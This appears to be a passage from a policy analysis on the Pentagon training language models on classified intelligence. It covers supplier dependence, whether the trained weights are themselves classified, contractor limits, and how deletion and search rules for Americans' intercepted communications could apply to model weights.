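If a supplier withdrew, the Department could physically keep running a trained model as long as it controlled a copy of the weights and the software that runs them. It would have less control over a service like OpenAI's, which the company operates itself.

Federal law would give the Department some help. The owner of a patent or copyright can sue the government for compensation but can't get a court order to stop the government's use. It is unclear how much this rule would help with model weights, because companies protect them mainly through secrecy and contracts, and courts have not settled whether copyright covers them. Trope explains that under an ordinary procurement contract, a company must also keep working during a dispute. A prototype agreement includes that duty only if the two sides agree to it.

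A license would be less useful if the Department barred the supplier. After Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Department ordered its staff to remove the company's products. If those products had included a version of Claude trained on classified data, staff would have had to give it up unless officials made an exception.

The Department could then train another company's model. The table shows what the Department could reuse, but its contents are partly inferred because no such contract is public.

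| Part of the old work | Could the Department use it with a new supplier? |
|---|---|
| The classified files | Yes |
| Question-and-answer pairs and test questions | Yes, if the contract gave it rights to whatever company staff wrote |
| The training program | Perhaps, with changes and a license |
| The adapter or trained weights | No, since they fit only the old model |
| The old model's answers, as training material | Technically yes, but commercial licenses often forbid using answers to build a competing model |
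| Results of safety and leak tests | No, since testers would have to examine the new model |

The Department would therefore lose time more than knowledge. Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks, far longer than the training should take.

Dependence on suppliers has caused the Department problems before. Trope recounts that in 2006 congressional auditors found the Air Force had to change its maintenance plans for aircraft because it had not bought the necessary rights to technical data. But a language model may be out of date within months, whereas aircraft stay in service for decades. If the Department keeps its files and tests organized, it will depend less on any one model than it did on the maker of a transport plane.

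Hegseth's January orders should also make switching easier. According to Courtney, they require systems with modular connections that another company can use without the main contractor's help. Staff could then replace the model inside a larger system without rebuilding the rest.

### Whether weights trained on secrets are secret

The government could classify the weights even if a company owned them. Executive Order 13526 covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Most classified documents are classified derivatively, which means that someone reuses classified information and carries over its markings. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) gives the example of a summary that draws mostly on less sensitive documents but is Top Secret as a whole because it also uses a few Top Secret sentences.

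The cautious reading is that training does the same thing. The opposing argument is that weights hold general patterns, and that a model doesn't meaningfully contain a report it can't reveal. The order doesn't mention models and supports either argument. Under its rule on compilation, even a model trained only on unclassified files could become classified if it connected them in a revealing way.

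Thirteen days after the March report, the Information Security Oversight Office, or ISOO (2026), which oversees the classification system, reminded agencies that the order applies to AI systems. It prohibited staff from entering classified information into any system connected to an unaccredited environment, but it did not address the status of weights after training. The Pentagon had started on its own guidance two years earlier. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), the head of the Pentagon's generative AI task force said he could not call his mission complete without a classification guide. That work does not seem to have produced a public answer about the status of weights.

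The closest official answer is *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for the intelligence agencies from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. It requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" the classified data it has been exposed to. Avril Haines, then the director, signed the directive in January 2025, and her successors have since amended other parts of it.

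If a model can reasonably reveal the data it was trained on, its answers start with the highest classification and the tightest restrictions in that data. For example, if such a model trains on a million Secret reports and one Top Secret report from a compartment, even an office vacation schedule it drafts would start as Top Secret and restricted to that compartment. Staff may use a lower marking where existing classification guidance supports it. If the model can't reasonably reveal the data, staff classify its answers as they would the same text written by a person.

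Haines limited where a model may be kept, though she did not declare the weights themselves classified. A model must stay on systems approved for whatever it could reveal, including any secret capability that the model itself would expose. An adapter that reads images from an undisclosed type of sensor might therefore have to stay on classified systems, even if it never reproduced an image.

It is sensible to judge a model by what secrets could be extracted from it, but that test is hard to pass. Extraction experiments show that a model can retain text that testers fail to extract, so an official who clears a model has to be confident that its secrets won't get out, which tests can't prove. The cautious choice is to keep weights trained on classified data on classified systems.

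The directive covers intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, such as the NSA. It does not cover models that the Department provides to them for other work, outside the intelligence networks, and it does not bind ordinary military units. The March plan may or may not fall under the directive.

### What a company could take home

Cleared contractors follow a separate set of federal rules, 32 CFR Part 117. The agency that awards a classified contract must tell the company what is classified and at what level, and the company must follow those instructions when it marks new material. For a training contract, the instructions could settle whether the model's weights are classified, and at what level, before anyone writes a general rule. After the contract ends, the company can keep classified material only within limits the government sets. It also needs approval before it publishes even unclassified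 information about the contract.

| What the company might want | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The trained weights or adapter | They stay inside unless officials find that they reveal nothing classified |
| A commercial model trained on the military model's answers | Not allowed if the answers are classified |
| Examples of the model failing on real files | Classified like the files |
| General engineering lessons | Probably unclassified, but the government may need to review them first |
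| The skill that cleared employees gain | They may use it elsewhere but may never disclose the secrets |

Engineering lessons are probably the most valuable thing a company could lawfully bring back. Its staff might learn, for instance, how much ordinary text to mix with the reports, which would improve commercial products too without revealing anything about the reports. A note that the model confuses two types of foreign missile would be different, because it would reveal what the agencies have been watching.

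The company therefore can't expect its public model to learn from the Department's files. It would get payment and experience, but it would have to keep the military version separate for as long as that version existed. Employees who move between the two projects would make this separation harder, because they would remember what they had read.

### Data about Americans

American intelligence agencies mostly watch foreigners, but some of those foreigners talk to Americans, so intercepted messages contain Americans' names and words. Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The Pentagon's procedures generally allow it to keep unevaluated information for up to five years, according to Feldman, although some information collected abroad has a longer limit. Analysts may keep information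 longer if they find a valid intelligence reason to do so.

Stricter rules apply to communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That section, which Congress added in 2008, allows the government to obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. A special court must approve the procedures that limit how agencies search, keep and share the messages. After about five years, the NSA must generally delete messages that nobody has found to be useful intelligence. It must destroy some much sooner, for example if the target turns out to have been in the United States.

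These duties are settled law. The difficulty is in applying them to weights:

| Duty | With stored files | With a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete on time | Staff delete the file and its copies | There is no separate file to delete |
| Control searches | Staff record a search for an American and justify it | A question may draw on the data without searching for anything |
| Limit sharing | Staff send one report to a person who needs it | Every user relies on weights that the whole training set has changed |
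| Let people see and correct their records, where the Privacy Act requires it | Staff look up the person's name | There is no record to show or correct |

Government lawyers concluded in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) that an agency does not usually "collect" the data behind a commercial model just by acquiring the model. If the agency then trains the model on information it has collected itself, its existing rules on use, searches, retention and sharing apply. The agency should coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before using anything obtained under FISA.

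The lawyers also declined to authorize sharing. An agency that has trained a model on its own collection needs a separate review before it gives another agency or an outside body access. This requirement would apply if the whole Department wanted to use a model trained partly on the NSA's reports, and it could also apply to the company whose staff maintained the model.

The lawyers wrote that if an agency trains a model on data collected under Executive Order 12333, the order's search rules apply to users' questions. It is less clear whether Section 702's search rules would apply to questions about data collected under that law, because Congress defined a query there as using terms to retrieve stored communications. A lawyer could argue that a model retrieves nothing when it answers a question. The opposing argument is that a user who asks about a named American and gets what the intercepts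 contained has obtained the information the rule protects.

Feldman argues that the old rules make no sense for models. If one document in the training data reaches its deletion date, he writes, the agency may have to discard the whole model. He thinks cautious agency lawyers will therefore block training and push agencies towards commercial models they can't inspect. He proposes exempting models if their developers can show that they don't reveal personal information, and rewriting the rules to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it.

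He is right that the rules were written for files, but he may overstate both the obstacle and the safety of the alternative. The guidance allows training that has an authorized purpose and follows the rules. Models also sometimes store documents closely enough to repeat them, so storing and learning are harder to separate than his proposal requires. The Federal Trade Commission has already treated models as something to delete along with their data. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum destroy face recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. That order does not bind intelligence agencies, but it shows that requiring a model's deletion is workable.

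Regular retraining would meet many of the deletion dates without relying on unlearning methods. Before each round, staff would leave out every record due for deletion before the next one. If records arrive at a steady rate and all have the same time limit, then:

share left out = time between rounds ÷ time limit

With a five-year limit, an agency that retrained once a year would leave out 20 percent of its records, and one that retrained every month would leave out 1.7 percent. The Department already expects to replace its models often, so the extra cost of retraining might be modest. Staff would also have to destroy the old weights each time they retrained. An order to delete something immediately would still require unplanned retraining.

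The agencies could avoid much of the problem by training on finished reports instead of raw intercepts. Analysts usually replace an American's name in those reports with a general label, unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence. Other details can still identify the person.

### Existing law and what Congress has added

The Department responds to worries about surveillance by arguing that the law already binds every use, as it did when it demanded that suppliers accept all lawful uses. The argument is partly right. A contract can't make illegal surveillance legal, and the limits on intercepted messages apply whether an analyst reads them or a model processes them. The ODNI directive also requires intelligence agencies to train models only on artificial data or data they have obtained and used lawfully.

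But the law does not yet specify how to carry out several of these duties once the data is in a model's weights. Some of the rules are also easier to change than the phrase "existing law" suggests. The Attorney General and the agencies can rewrite the procedures under Executive Order 12333 without a vote in Congress, while changes to the Section 702 procedures need the surveillance court's approval. The 2024 guidance is even weaker. It was supposed to be reviewed every six months, but Feldman found no public revision. Secrecy also makes the rules harder to enforce, because people whose messages helped train a classified model would probably never find out.

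Congress has so far focused mainly on security. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered a Department-wide policy on AI security. According to Courtney, the policy must address threats including data leaks, tampering and attempts to extract a model. It could better protect trained weights, but Courtney's summary doesn't cover who owns them or when the Department must delete them.

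The intelligence committees have come closer to addressing who would control the model and its data. U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* already requires the director to maintain rules on how agencies buy, build, share and keep AI and its data. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2026, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5167* (2025), went further with a section on "harmonizing policies on the use of classified data in training or refining" AI models. The heading suggests that agencies were following different policies months before the March report. A committee's bill does not bind anyone until Congress enacts it.

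The Senate committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has 11 sections on AI. Their headings cover the use of AI in targeting, the labeling of its output and a ban on certain models, but none mentions training on classified data. One of these sections would revise the director's AI policies, and a section outside the 11 concerns the sharing of nonpublic information about Americans. S. 4656, the separate Senate bill on the Department's AI contracts, would cover training more directly.
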